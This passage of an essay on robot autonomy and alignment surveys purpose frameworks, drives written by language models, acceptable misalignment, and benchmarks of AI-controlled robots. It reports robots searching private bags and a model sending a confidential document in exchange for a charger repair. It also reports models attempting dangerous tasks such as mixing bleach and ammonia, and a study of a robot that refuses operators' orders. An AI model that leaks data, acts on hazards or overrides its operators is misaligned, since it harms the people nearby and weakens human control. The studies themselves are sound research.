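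It could also do harm. Baldassarre and colleagues mention breaking fragile objects, entering a forbidden room and searching inside a personal bag. A bag would attract a robot that seeks learning progress, because the contents are unfamiliar and the zip is difficult but learnable, and nothing in the reward marks the bag as private. In *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework*, the April 2025 revision of their 2024 paper, they call this the autonomy-alignment problem, which is how to keep a robot's learning relevant to what people want done and its behaviour in line with people's broader purposes.

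The problem also shows up in how researchers measure open-ended learning. Baldassarre and colleagues describe two phases. In the first, the robot explores without a task. In the second, it attempts tasks drawn at random from everything a user might ask for in that environment. The aim of the first phase is to maximise

score = average of R(g) over all possible tasks g,

where R(g) is how well the robot does at task g. If a kitchen offers 100 equally likely tasks and the robot can do 40 of them perfectly and the rest not at all, it scores 0.4. But if the family only ever wants five tasks, and all five are among the 60 that it never learned, the robot is useless to them. It would have done better to spend its time on those five, and a purpose is meant to tell it so in advance.

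### Sorting fruit in two kitchens

Baldassarre and colleagues' framework has three levels: people's purposes, the robot's built-in needs and learned missions, and the particular states in each environment that satisfy them. The missions connect the other two levels, so they have to be general enough to apply in a new environment and specific enough for the robot to tell whether it is succeeding.

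The mathematical definition of a purpose starts with the measurements that matter to it. If someone wants some apples in a basket on the table, these could be the number of apples in the basket and the basket's distance from the table. A utility function gives each combination of measurements a value, for example between 0 and 1, which might rise with the number of apples and fall with the distance. The purpose consists of all the combinations whose value isn't zero. Negative values can represent things to avoid, such as hurting somebody. The robot's mission uses corresponding measurements from the robot's own sensors, and the mission's values come from the person's purpose.

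If the purpose is to sort fruit, a simple measurement would be the share of the fruit that is in a container with only its own kind. In a kitchen with four bananas and two pineapples on the worktop, the share starts at 0. It rises to 0.67 when the robot puts the bananas in a basket and to 1 when it puts the pineapples in a case. A second kitchen has apples, pears, a pot and a plate, so the goal of bananas in the basket doesn't apply there. The measurement still works, so the robot can recognise apples in the pot and pears on the plate as a good result and store it as a goal for that kitchen.

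A robot could easily learn the wrong mission, which Baldassarre and colleagues call the alignment problem. If its owner shows it only the finished result in the first kitchen, it can't tell whether to sort fruit by kind or by colour, because all the bananas are yellow and all the pineapples are brown. If some of the apples in the second kitchen are green, a robot that sorts by colour will put them with the green pears.

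Showing the robot examples from several kitchens would help. A designer could also build the purpose in as a need, or the person and the robot could both represent it in ordinary language. With ordinary language, the purpose and the mission can be the same sentence, although the person and the robot may still connect its words to different things.

How much the robot has to learn depends on what the user wants. Someone who just wants the fruit put away needs the robot to produce only one acceptable arrangement reliably, while someone who plans to give more exact instructions later needs it to be good at all of them. Suppose there are four acceptable arrangements and the robot succeeds at them 90%, 20%, 10% and 0% of the time. By Baldassarre and colleagues' measures, it scores 0.9, its best result, for the user who needs only one arrangement, and 0.3, its average, for the user who needs all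 four. Curiosity is more valuable to the second user, because the robot has to practise arrangements that nobody has asked for yet.

The robot also has to work out what its mission means in a new kitchen, which Baldassarre and colleagues call the grounding problem. They suggest that it should identify the objects around it, check which ones are fruit or containers, imagine an arrangement that would satisfy the mission, and adopt that as its goal. The robot needs to classify objects as the kitchen's owner would, and it can get this wrong in small ways. For example, a botanist would call a tomato a fruit but the owner, like a cook, may not, and the owner may not count the cat's bowl as a container.

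A robot that has a goal may still lack the skills to reach it. In *Motivation as a tool for designing lifelong learning robots*, Romero, Bellas and colleagues (2020) explain that curiosity is still useful here because, in most environments, only a few states satisfy any of a robot's practical needs, and the robot may have to learn several skills before it reaches one. They therefore add drives that reward the robot for learning along the way. A mission can direct this learning, for example by pointing the robot's camera at fruit and containers so that the robot practises gripping pears instead of flicking light switches.

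A robot with missions and needs also has to decide which to act on first. Baldassarre and colleagues suggest a strict ranking, in which the robot must satisfy a higher-ranked need to a set level before it attends to anything lower. Alternatively, priorities can change with how well the robot is currently doing on each need or mission and how likely it is to succeed. The robot then chooses partly at random, with odds that favour higher priorities. Taking the chance of success into account would help a robot like Maggie, which might otherwise keep trying to use a broken charger.

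Random choice is acceptable only for some decisions. Under softmax, the suggested formula for setting the odds, an option with a priority of 2 is chosen over one with a priority of 1 about 73% of the time. Few owners would mind if a robot occasionally sorted fruit when charging was slightly more important. But they would mind if it ignored a child on the stairs 27% of the time, so safety should always take precedence over other goals.

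People may also discover what they want only by watching the robot. Baldassarre and colleagues imagine an owner who gives a robot the purpose of visiting people during the day. The robot visits them at night too, because nothing discourages it. The owner adds a penalty of 10 for night visits and a reward of up to 1 for charging at night, so a night when it does both can score −9. If the robot keeps charging during the day, the owner may have to add a penalty for that as well. The owner never has to tell the robot which route to take or where to find the charger. But the purpose grows one exception at a time, which makes it uncomfortably similar to the list of goals that Rolf and Crook thought nobody could complete.

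### From a spoken purpose to a working drive

Baldassarre and colleagues leave open how a robot should turn a person's words into a mission. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues built a system that uses language models to do this in three stages. The first model talks to the user, who decides when the robot has understood the purpose. The second breaks the purpose into missions and gives each one a weight. The third writes a drive function for each mission as a line of code. The robot then learns which actions reduce its drives.

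To test the conversation stage, Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues wrote 45 vague requests, such as "Place the apples where they belong", for three tasks: arranging apples by colour, sorting cylinders into baskets and stacking cylinders by size. They scored the system's final description of each task by its similarity to an ideal one, with 1 meaning identical in meaning. The original requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Descriptions produced through conversation scored significantly higher than those the model produced without asking questions. Adding a picture of the intended result made little difference to the final score but reduced the average conversation from 4.5 rounds to 3. Without a picture, some conversations took as many as 11 rounds.

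Translating the descriptions into drives was less reliable. For the stacking task, an expert judged the drives invalid in 6 of 15 cases. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues attribute most failures to remaining ambiguity in the descriptions. They also noticed that repeated runs produced essentially the same drives when the description was clear, but often different drives when it was ambiguous. A robot could generate its drives several times before acting and ask another question if they differed.

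Finally, the researchers tested the complete system on a robot whose purpose was to put a red cylinder in a box and to press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. They ran the experiment ten times, with 50 trials each. The robot quickly learned the right sequence of actions and consistently achieved its purpose in three or four iterations, close to the practical minimum. The researchers would expect a robot that explored only for novelty to be less direct.

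The result shows that drives written by a language model can guide a robot's learning, but only in a very simple setting. The robot worked at a table with a few objects, and its user had described exactly what to do when the cylinder was out of reach. A kitchen would have many more objects, some hidden or unfamiliar, and several people with different wishes.

The missions in the apple task are also less general than Baldassarre and colleagues' framework requires. The four missions are to hold the red apple, put it on the right of the table, hold the green apple, and put it on the left. Their weights rise from 0.2 to 0.8 to reflect the order of the task. This looks much more like a plan than a set of lasting purposes, and a robot couldn't use it with other fruit.

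Each drive for holding an apple is zero only while the robot is holding that apple, so it rises again when the robot lets go. Unless another part of the system stopped it, the robot would have a reason to pick up an apple it had just put in the right place, even though the user wanted it to hold the apple only in order to move it. Sloman's remark about a sub-goal that outlives its reason, which Luck and d'Inverno report, fits this case.

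### How much misalignment is acceptable?

Richard Duro and Vieri Giuliano Santucci, two of the people behind the purpose framework, also contributed to *Acceptable Misalignment*, in which van Lier and colleagues argue that no method can fully align a robot with human values. One approach would be to build robots that are moral agents themselves. Van Lier and colleagues doubt this is realistic, because it might require something like consciousness, which nobody knows how to build. Even if it worked, a robot that made its own moral choices might not share our values.

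The other approach is to give robots a set of values to follow, and van Lier and colleagues identify four obstacles. Somebody has to choose the values, and in a family, parents, teenagers and visiting grandparents may disagree. A short list, such as being helpful and safe, leaves a lot open to interpretation, while a longer one is likely to contain conflicts. Values also change. Parents who like the robot to check a six-year-old's school bag for a forgotten lunch may not want it to look in the bag when the child is sixteen. And the robot may fail to learn all the exceptions and background assumptions that people take for granted.

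Disagreement is the most convincing of these obstacles, since a robot can't fully match values that contradict one another. The other three are better evidence that alignment is difficult than that it is impossible in theory. But difficulty is enough to support van Lier and colleagues' practical conclusion that robots will continue to do things people don't want. They add that even a robot that matches our values very closely could do something intolerable.

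They therefore ask when the remaining risk is acceptable, and compare the problem to designing a playground. Children will fall in any playground, but the designer can make sure they don't fall far or land on anything hard. For a robot, van Lier and colleagues set three conditions on the risk that remains after all reasonable precautions.

There have to be credible limits to the harm the robot can do. Whether there are depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, how many people it could affect, how vulnerable they are, and whether anyone can put it right. A robot that puts a pear in the wrong bowl every day could meet this condition, but one that might start a fire once in ten years could not.

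The risk also has to be justified to the people who bear it. Customers sometimes accept a product because they lack information or alternatives, so good sales don't prove that its risks are fair. A robot that looks inside bags might suit its owner, but a babysitter whose bag it searches hasn't agreed to the search.

Finally, people have to be able to revise the assessment when circumstances change. Van Lier and colleagues mention, for example, that rising temperatures have made some playground equipment hot enough to burn children, a danger its designers may not have had to consider.

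To meet these conditions, Van Lier and colleagues propose introducing robots in stages. Developers would first test what a robot can do and remove misleading features, such as eyes that can't see. A group of experts would then decide where people could use it safely. Next, the robot would learn on the job in an organisation such as a museum or hospital, where several people could supervise it and stop any behaviour that proved harmful or unhelpful. The behaviour that remained would set the limits on what robots could learn in private homes. They compare this final stage to keeping pets. We can't predict exactly what a dog will do, but we know roughly what it is capable of, and we require special licences for some exotic animals.

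The proposal is sensible, but nobody has tried it, and van Lier and colleagues leave open who would supervise the stages. The move from organisations to homes seems particularly difficult. A robot can learn in a museum not to touch the exhibits, but it can't learn there whose bags it may open in a particular family. If the museum's limits are tight, the robot may be unable to learn what its owners want, and if they are loose, the family will have to do much of the supervision.

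### Objections from both sides

People who think real autonomy requires goals of one's own could object that a mission is just another form of instruction. Baldassarre and colleagues' definitions give this objection some support, because a mission gets all its value from somebody's purpose. When the purpose and the mission are both in ordinary language, the mission may even be the sentence the user spoke. Romero and colleagues likewise describe needs and drives as a way for designers to put a purpose into a robot when they don't know where it will work. By Luck and d'Inverno's standard, a mission isn't a motivation, because it derives from a further goal.

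A mission can still apply at more times and in more places than most instructions. "Put the apples in the pot" is finished once the apples are in the pot, and a robot can't follow it in a kitchen without a pot. A mission to keep the fruit sorted applies again whenever someone brings home more fruit, and the robot can pursue it in a kitchen its owner has never seen. Baldassarre and colleagues also allow a robot to create new missions that help it achieve the ones it already has, although they say this would require much more powerful algorithms.

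The objection is right that the robot follows a standard set by people, but the robot has to work out more for itself than the objection implies. The missions in the tabletop experiment were too specific to show how well a robot would do this. A better test would be to teach a robot a mission in one kitchen and see which goals it chose in several others.

People who want to keep control of a robot's goals have a different worry, that curiosity can produce surprises even within an agreed purpose. A robot learning to sort fruit might squeeze every pear to find out how soft it is, or drop apples to see where they roll. If it seeks learning progress, it will continue for as long as its predictions improve, and bruised fruit won't count against it unless somebody included that in the purpose. The purpose could also give the robot a new reason to open a private bag, since there might be an apple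 inside. A rule against opening bags wouldn't stop it from searching coat pockets or lunch boxes.

Owners could reduce the surprises by having the robot practise in simulation, use only fruit they have set aside, or ask before it handles anything new, but each of these would also reduce what it learns about their home. How much freedom to allow depends partly on what the robot might do with it. A family can replace a bruised pear for very little, but if the robot reads a private letter while looking for fruit, they can't undo that.

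## Does judging importance require motivations of one's own?

The two sides' first disagreement is about what a robot needs to judge importance. The answer "motivations of its own" combines three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a robot needs some standard of importance. A stronger claim is that the standard has to be inside the robot. The strongest is that the standard has to concern the robot's own good, so that things matter because they could help or harm the robot.

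### What each side accepts

Almost everyone in the dispute agrees that a robot needs some standard for judging importance. Ma and Narayanan, who doubt that survival is essential to intelligence, explain why prediction alone can't supply one. A purely predictive model captures which things tend to go together, but nothing in it ranks one outcome above another. A robot could predict that somebody will trip over the toy on the stairs and still have no reason to move it.

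Whether the standard has to be inside the robot depends on what "inside" means. If it means only that the robot's software contains the standard and applies it without help, people who want to set robots' goals can agree that it has to be inside, as Bryson does. Dario's robot could ask its owner to make some judgements, but a robot working alone can't always do that. Luck and d'Inverno also require a motivation that serves no further goal.

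The claim about the robot's own good is much more divisive. Man and Damasio accept some version of it, as does Steels. Boden does too, although she thinks that no computer can meet its requirement. Bryson rejects the claim, as do Ma and Narayanan. Patel and Chernova don't rely on it, and neither do Botelho and colleagues. Luck and d'Inverno want autonomous agents to have motivations but don't need the claim either, since a liking for order would count as a motivation whether or not tidiness did the robot any good.

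A machine that ranks things well with nothing at stake would therefore be evidence against the strongest claim. It might still not care about anything, as Boden would say, but a family could accept that if the robot moved the toy.

### Choosing rocks on Mars

NASA's Mars rovers have for years ranked objects by standards that people set. Communication with Earth is slow and limited, so a rover that has just finished a long drive may be surrounded by rocks that no scientist has seen. Curiosity can analyse a rock by firing a laser at it. It could fire in a fixed direction, but NASA JPL, which operates the rover, reports that such blind measurements often miss the materials scientists prefer. Small features are even harder to hit, because the pointing is typically uncertain by about two milliradians, or 6 mm at three metres, which is enough to miss a thin mineral vein.

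Software called AEGIS improves on this. It finds rocks in a camera image, ranks them against the science team's priorities and aims the instrument at the best candidate. On the newer rover Perseverance, the criteria include size, shape and brightness, according to the *Endurance Science Workshop 2023 Final Report* (2025). *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (2017) reports that Curiosity has used AEGIS routinely since May 2016. Over 2.5 km of terrain new to Curiosity, AEGIS selected the preferred material more than 93% of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 24% without it, according to the survey *AI for Science in Space* (2026).

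These figures show that a machine can pick out important objects in a place nobody has visited, by a standard unrelated to its own good, since no rock on the list could recharge the rover or repair a wheel. They don't show that AEGIS chooses as well as a geologist, because blind pointing is a weak baseline. The survey suggests that a fair comparison would give the geologist the same images and the same time to decide.

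AEGIS is much less helpful when a rock matters for a reason nobody anticipated. A system looking for large, bright rocks would probably pass by a small, dull one, even if it contained something extraordinary. Scientists still decide whether an unexpected observation deserves a closer look, and *Space AI* (2025) describes the software as carrying out a bounded extension of their plan.

### A rover with needs

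Coddington's *Motivations for MADbot* describes a design that makes it possible to test part of the question of whether needs of its own would help a rover. The rover's motivations include conserving energy, collecting new data, sending its images to a lander and checking its position. Each of these four monitors one number, such as battery charge or the time since the last panoramic picture, and creates a goal when that number crosses a threshold.

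In her worked example, scientists ask the rover to photograph two objects. It starts with 100 units of charge. By the time it has photographed the first object, 116 units of time have passed without a panorama. This exceeds the threshold of 100, so the rover creates a goal to take one, and its planner fits this into the existing plan. Later, the charge falls to 30, below its threshold of 40, so the rover creates a goal to recharge.

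By then it has just left a charging point. Adding up the battery charge its actions used shows that it arrived there with exactly 40 units, which was not yet below the threshold, and drove on. The planner had no information about battery use, so it did not favour charging while the rover was there. Coddington warns that such a rover can run out of power, especially because the planner often puts a newly created goal at the end of the plan.

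She also tried replacing these four motivations with limits set at the same numbers, so that the plan could never let the charge fall too low, for example. Only one of three planning programs solved the whole problem this way. Its plan contained unnecessary actions but broke none of the limits. However, the rover did nothing once it had no goals from outside. With motivations, it would keep taking panoramas and sending them to the lander.

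This is an advantage for a machine that is often out of contact, but it came from having goals generated continuously, and most of those goals served the scientists. A standing order to take a panorama every 100 units of time would have had much the same effect. Conserving energy, the motivation closest to the rover's own good, was the one that worked better as a limit in the planner. Coddington proposes treating critical resources such as charge as limits and less critical matters such as new pictures as motivations.

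Her design doesn't judge importance either. It has a component for choosing among competing goals, but she leaves how it would choose to future work.

### Tasks that robots propose

Language models gave robots a much broader source of standards. In 2022, Google's SayCan used one to break a task into steps, such as fetching a rag to clean up a spill, as Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* recounts, but a person still chose the task. In January 2024, Google DeepMind presented AutoRT, in which the models proposed tasks too. One model described what a robot's camera saw, and a language model suggested tasks and checked them against written rules, which the team called a robot constitution. The rules excluded tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. Over seven months, AutoRT ran up to 20 robots at a time and collected about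 77,000 trials to use as training data.

AutoRT shows that a robot can find its own tasks without having needs. It is weaker evidence that such a robot can judge importance, because rules of this kind exclude bad tasks but don't determine which of the remaining ones is most worth doing. Moving a sponge from one end of a table to the other is useless to the people in the room, but it can produce useful training data.

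A 2026 system called HomeBody had a more practical reason to decide what was worth its attention. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf*, researchers from Stanford and Caltech told a humanoid, in effect, that it was a kitchen robot and should explore the room. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose where it looked. When somebody later asked for their medication without saying where it was, the robot searched its stored images, found the right drawer and handed over the pills. So far the team has shown two tasks in one laboratory kitchen, and people specified both.

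### Delivering butter

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could make the judgements that an ordinary errand requires. Each model controlled a small wheeled robot with a camera and a tray. The model saw photographs and a map, then chose one action at a time, such as driving to a location, sending a message or waiting. Each model attempted six tasks five times each, all connected with delivering butter in a home or office. For comparison, three people controlled the same robot through a web page.

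The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the trials, while people averaged 95%. Two tasks depended on noticing something the instruction left out. In one, the person who wanted the butter had moved from the place marked on the map. People always noticed and either asked or kept looking, but no model did. In the other, the robot had to make sure somebody had taken the butter before returning to its charger. The models did this in 10% of trials and people in 67%. In one trial, Grok 4 announced the delivery and was driving back to the charger six seconds later.

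These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. Still, their failures don't suggest that a robot needs something at stake. A robot that leaves with the butter still on its tray has missed something that matters to the person, and a stronger need to recharge would only give it another reason to leave.

Sharrock and colleagues also saw how a model responded when the robot's own condition became urgent. During development, the robot's battery was running out and its charging dock stopped working, while the software kept prompting the model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, to dock. At first the model responded sensibly, reporting the failed attempts and a battery at 19%, and recommending that somebody check the dock. After many more failures, it was producing pages of jokes, including a therapy session for the robot and a musical about docking. Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce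 this with newer models, although Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failure.

Recharging was an instruction that the software repeated, and the model had no separate need for it, so the text need not be read as fear of dying. It resembles familiar human jokes about desperate computers, including one quoted from a film. The dull response at the beginning was the useful one, and it required only a battery reading and some idea of how docks fail.

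The episode led the team to test whether a low battery could make models behave badly. They made the models believe that the charger was broken and offered to fix it in return for a picture of a confidential document on someone's laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture, possibly without recognising that the document was confidential. GPT-5 declined to share what was on the screen but revealed where the laptop was. Only a matching trial with a full battery could show whether the threat to the robot made any difference.

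A robot does need to know about its own body. The models sometimes tried to drive the robot down stairs, but began to avoid stairs once the team told them it had wheels. This supports Botelho and colleagues' point that what counts as an obstacle depends on a system's limits. But the models only lacked a fact about the robot, which they could use without any wish to avoid damage.

### Duties that nobody states

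By October 2026, general-purpose models had become far better at controlling robots. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested Astra on 12 existing benchmarks. Astra could study demonstrations beforehand and, on most benchmarks, take up to ten times the usual number of steps. It scored nearly perfectly on several benchmarks and reached 81.9% on RoboDojo, a difficult set of manipulation tasks. On physical robots, without demonstrations, it picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials but failed to insert a plug in all 11 trials.

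The researchers then built a simulated one-bedroom flat to study a situation the benchmarks left out. A person states a need, such as wanting breakfast, and the robot also has duties that nobody mentions, such as closing the fridge. The simulation keeps running while the model generates its response.

Astra made some very human-looking mistakes. While putting groceries away, it opened the fridge for the milk, then started carrying fruit to the table and left the door open for nearly eight minutes. While moving a book, it knocked other things off the desk with its arm. It kept pushing an unfamiliar tap handle that it should have turned, and the sink overflowed. It watched an egg cook and correctly decided to switch the burner off once the egg had set, but the burner stayed on for about another 90 seconds and the egg charred.

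The researchers stress that these episodes were few and qualitative, but they still help show what was missing. With the egg, Astra had the right standard but acted too slowly. With the tap, it didn't understand the mechanism. The open fridge is the most relevant case, because Astra seems to have lost track of something it had changed itself. A need for self-preservation would not have helped, since warm milk doesn't harm a robot. A drive that rose while the door stayed open might have. The neutral formula for drives allows one, but it would concern the family's food rather than the robot's own needs.

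The researchers' proposed scoring for breakfast shows how detailed such a standard can be without including what is good for the robot. In their example, toast is worth 0.5, an egg with toast 0.8, and an egg with toast and coffee 1. A separate value for timing stays at 1 until the person leaves after 15 minutes, then falls steadily to zero at 30 minutes. If a designer multiplies the two, an egg with toast after 15 minutes scores 0.8, while adding coffee but serving everything after 21 minutes scores only 0.6, so coffee is worth making only if it doesn't delay the meal much. Other rules would require the robot to close the fridge within a minute and turn off an empty burner within two.

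Robots also need to look after their own hardware, and Astra did some of this without a built-in need. When Astra controlled a robotic hand, the finger joints repeatedly stalled under load. Astra had set a temperature limit for itself, and the attempt stopped when the hand reached 62°C. Protecting the hand was useful for the task, which is enough to explain the precaution. The precaution was crude because Astra had no direct measure of the load on the joints. On another robot, an overheated torso ended both attempts at collecting flowers.

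A more recent test suggests that even telling a model explicitly that an object is important may not be enough to protect it. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports on nine models that controlled a simulated humanoid in November 2026. In one experiment, the testers told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine broke it at least once. The models grasped objects poorly throughout the benchmark, so they may have judged the dish's importance correctly but lacked the skill to protect it.

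AI models controlling robots sometimes follow an instruction despite a hazard that ought to matter more. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* covers a September 2026 test by Robocurve, a company that evaluates robots. Robocurve asked models controlling real robot arms to do dangerous things, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or pouring containers labelled bleach and ammonia into one cup. Excluding a task that involved stabbing a doll, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 attempted what they were asked to do in 158 of 160 trials. Claude refused to stab the doll in all 20 of its trials, while Astra never refused.

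This is the best evidence here that borrowed standards can fail badly, because people have written at length about the danger of mixing bleach and ammonia. Self-preservation would give a robot a reason to refuse a task that could make a can explode, since the blast could wreck its arm. But it would give the robot no such reason to avoid mixing bleach and ammonia, because the gas harms lungs, which robots don't have. A robot that judged hazards by its own good would get some of them right by luck and miss others that are just as serious for the people nearby.

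### Thirty hours on an island

In all these tests, people supplied some of the goals. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) wanted to know what an AI agent would do without being given any goals. They connected Claude Opus 4.7 to a simulated body on an island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent received text descriptions of its surroundings and could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. Thirteen copies each spent 30 hours there alone. The island and the agent's working memory reset every hour, but the agent could keep notes in files.

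The instructions gave the agent no task and did not ask it to invent one, but they were not neutral. A file described the agent as curious and easily bored, and whenever it stopped, the software sent a message that ended, "Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without the personality file and with a shorter introduction, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. These agents still received the automatic message, so every agent had some encouragement to carry on. An agent could in effect decline by replying with a single full stop, and some did.

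Most agents did much more. They climbed hills, built towers, bowled the rock at cubes and tested how objects moved. One agent made a different picture from the cubes in each of 25 consecutive hours. Another reviewed its record of 50 juggling catches, found that the cubes had never properly left its hands, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Agents built on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 tried a much narrower range of activities, so this behaviour depends heavily on the model.

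Cloos and colleagues then tested whether the activity had any consequences by giving the agents four tasks and comparing them with 13 new copies that had no notes from the island. Each agent had an hour per task.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | New to the island |
|---|---|---|
| Build more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 agents | 2 of 13 agents |
| Put objects on the highest point | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
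| Throw a block onto the highest point | 3 of 13 failed | more than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | similar scores | similar scores |

The model was the same in both groups, so the notes must account for the difference. Cloos and colleagues checked this by editing the notes. Many agents had discovered that throwing the rock hard enough produced extra cubes. Deleting every mention of this from one agent's notes cut its average from six towers to two and left its other scores unchanged. Notes could also hurt performance: one agent had falsely written that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted the claim.

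Six agents found that a block goes much higher if the agent throws it while jumping. The researchers didn't know that their simulation allowed this, because a coding model had added the effect when it wrote the program. When the researchers removed the trick from one agent's notes, that agent took 19 minutes to land a block on the highest point, up from one minute.

These tests show that the agents learned useful things from activities nobody had assigned. They don't show that the activities mattered to the agents, or that choosing them freely was what helped, since agents that followed a list of exercises for 30 hours might have learned as much or more. But the agents set themselves goals, noticed what was surprising and pursued it, even though they had no battery to charge and no body they could permanently damage. This challenges the view that a machine needs something to lose before it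 can do these things.

### Where human judgement runs out

The agents may have borrowed their sense of importance from people. Bowling, juggling records and pictures of constellations all come from human culture, and a model trained on human writing has absorbed many human judgements about what is worth doing. If so, the island shows only that a machine can use judgements made by people, who have needs, without having needs of its own. The same could be true of ValuePlanner, the household agent that weighed seven values, because it also relied on language models.

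That seems largely right, but if a robot can apply someone else's standard well, then judging importance doesn't require motivations that concern the robot's own good.

A more serious worry is that borrowed judgement will fail where no human judgement exists. The rock on Mars that fits no priority is one example. Another might be a household robot hearing a new kind of appliance make a sound that nobody had described. But a robot in an unfamiliar situation can lack either facts or values, and these call for different remedies. The agents on the island lacked facts about throwing, which they learned by experimenting. If the appliance were leaking something poisonous, the robot would need to discover that, but it wouldn't need a new value to know that poisoning the family is bad.

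Cases that also lack a value are harder to find. Suppose a rover came across a structure unlike anything in the scientific literature, and examining it would use the charge the rover needed to finish its assigned survey. The scientists might disagree about what to do even if they could see the structure. A need for charge would settle the question for the rover, but it counts against anything that drains the battery, so the rover would leave the structure alone. Curiosity would favour a closer look, but it needn't concern the rover's own good, and a designer could install it because scientists want discoveries.

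### The same robot with and without needs

A direct comparison could settle much of this. It would use identical robots with the same model, instructions and sensors, including readings of their own battery and motor temperatures. Only the drives would differ:

| Version | What its drives cover |
|---|---|
| No drives | nothing, though it has the family's general purpose in words |
| Own needs | its charge, its motor temperatures and damage to its body |
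| Household drives | the fridge door, water on the floor and objects on the stairs |

The version with household drives matters because a robot's own needs might help only by prompting it to look around regularly. If household drives helped just as much, the benefit would not depend on the robot having a good of its own. All three versions would also have to get the same computing time, since Astra's egg burned while Astra was thinking.

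The trials would need events that the instructions don't rank. People who had seen neither the instructions nor the drives could write these events after the designers had finished. Some events should threaten only the robot, some only the people, and some neither, such as a bird that gets in through a window. Before the trials, a separate group of householders who didn't know how the robots worked could choose the responses they preferred. Where they couldn't agree, the researchers could judge the responses by their later consequences, as Cloos and colleagues did with their four tasks.

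If one version handled 60% of events well and another 75%, researchers would need about 150 events for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is practical in simulation but expensive with physical robots. A cheap first step would be to write the needs into an agent's files and then delete them, much as Cloos and colleagues removed the personality file.

The claim about the robot's own good would be best supported if the robot with its own needs made better decisions about events that threaten people but not the robot. Better decisions about charging would be unsurprising, and a limit in the planner might produce them too. If the robot with its own needs went to its charger while the bird flew into a lit burner, that would count against the claim.

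Man and Damasio could object that adding needs to a finished language model comes too late. In animals, needs shape what the animal learns to notice from the beginning, and a model trained on human text has already learned from writing shaped by human needs. A stricter comparison would train robots from scratch, with and without needs, and keep human judgements out of their training. That would be a fairer test of where standards of importance can come from, but a worse guide to building a household robot, because anyone building a robot to look after a family would want it to learn what people already know about what matters in a home.

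## Are robots with their own motivations harder to direct or less welcome?

A robot could be good at judging what is important and still be hard to stop or unpleasant to live with. Dario thought people were less willing to accept robots that act autonomously at home. Researchers have since measured how people react to such robots, but they have used "autonomous" in at least three senses.

Suppose the family's robot is washing up. If it leaves the sink to clear the toy off the stairs, it is acting without being asked. If a parent calls it back and it keeps going, it is declining an instruction. If it goes to its charger because its battery is low, it is acting on a need of its own. Any of these can happen without the others. A robot with no needs could refuse an order for the family's sake, and a robot that needs to charge could still ask permission before plugging itself in.

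### A teammate that refuses orders

Schermerhorn and Scheutz (2009), in *Dynamic Robot Autonomy*, asked ten students to lead a robot on an imaginary space mission. Each student searched a room for boxes that stood for rocks and solved the multiplication problems inside them. The robot had to send the results to a spacecraft within four minutes, from a place with a good signal, which only the robot could measure. The robot was simulated and appeared as a plain shape on a large screen, but the researchers led the students to believe it was a real robot in an identical room.

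Each student did three runs with a robot that only followed orders and three with a version that could also act on its own judgement. The second version's goals were to obey commands, find a good place to transmit and transmit in time. Each goal's priority was its importance multiplied by its urgency. Obedience kept the same priority, while the other goals became more urgent as time passed. After 150 seconds the robot would start looking for a signal unprompted, and after 195 seconds it would start transmitting. It could then refuse an order that interfered with these goals, and would explain why.

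| Average for each student | Only followed orders | Could act on its own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Successful transmissions, out of 3 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Problems solved correctly | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Commands given | 79.9 | 54.4 |
| Rating for "helpful", from 1 to 9 | 3.4 | 7.3 |
| Rating for acting like a team member | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Rating for seeming to disobey | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Rating for "annoying" | 4.8 | 2.7 |

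With only ten students, the differences in correct answers and annoyance could be due to chance, but the difference in transmissions is too large to be. The strangest result is that the students, on average, rated the autonomous version no more disobedient than the version that never refused an order, even though nine of the ten gave an order that the autonomous version refused. Schermerhorn and Scheutz conclude that people will overlook disobedience that helps the team. The question may also have measured disobedience poorly, since a robot that always obeyed should have scored well below 4.7.

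The experiment tested initiative and refusal together, so it can't show how people would have felt about either alone. It didn't test needs, because all the robot's goals served the mission. The autonomous version was also good at its job, while students using the other version had to direct the search for a signal while doing arithmetic. Schermerhorn and Scheutz planned to test a robot whose initiative harmed the mission, and they warned that people might be less tolerant of a disobedient robot in the same room.

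### When people hear that a robot can disobey

People react much less warmly to the general idea of a robot that can disobey. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed people in the United States a video of robots doing various tasks, presenting the robots either as autonomous and able to disregard human commands or as able only to follow them. People who saw the supposedly autonomous robots felt more threatened by robots in general, both as a danger to jobs, resources and safety and as a challenge to what makes humans distinctive. They also had more negative attitudes towards robots and were more opposed to robotics research.

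This description combined autonomy with the ability to disobey, so either could have caused the alarm. A smaller experiment by Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues, *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, helps to separate the two because it left out disobedience. The researchers invited 33 people to a house used for research, where a humanoid robot called Pepper asked them to help feed an absent friend's cat. A person always controlled Pepper, but the researchers told some participants that it was autonomous and told the others the truth.

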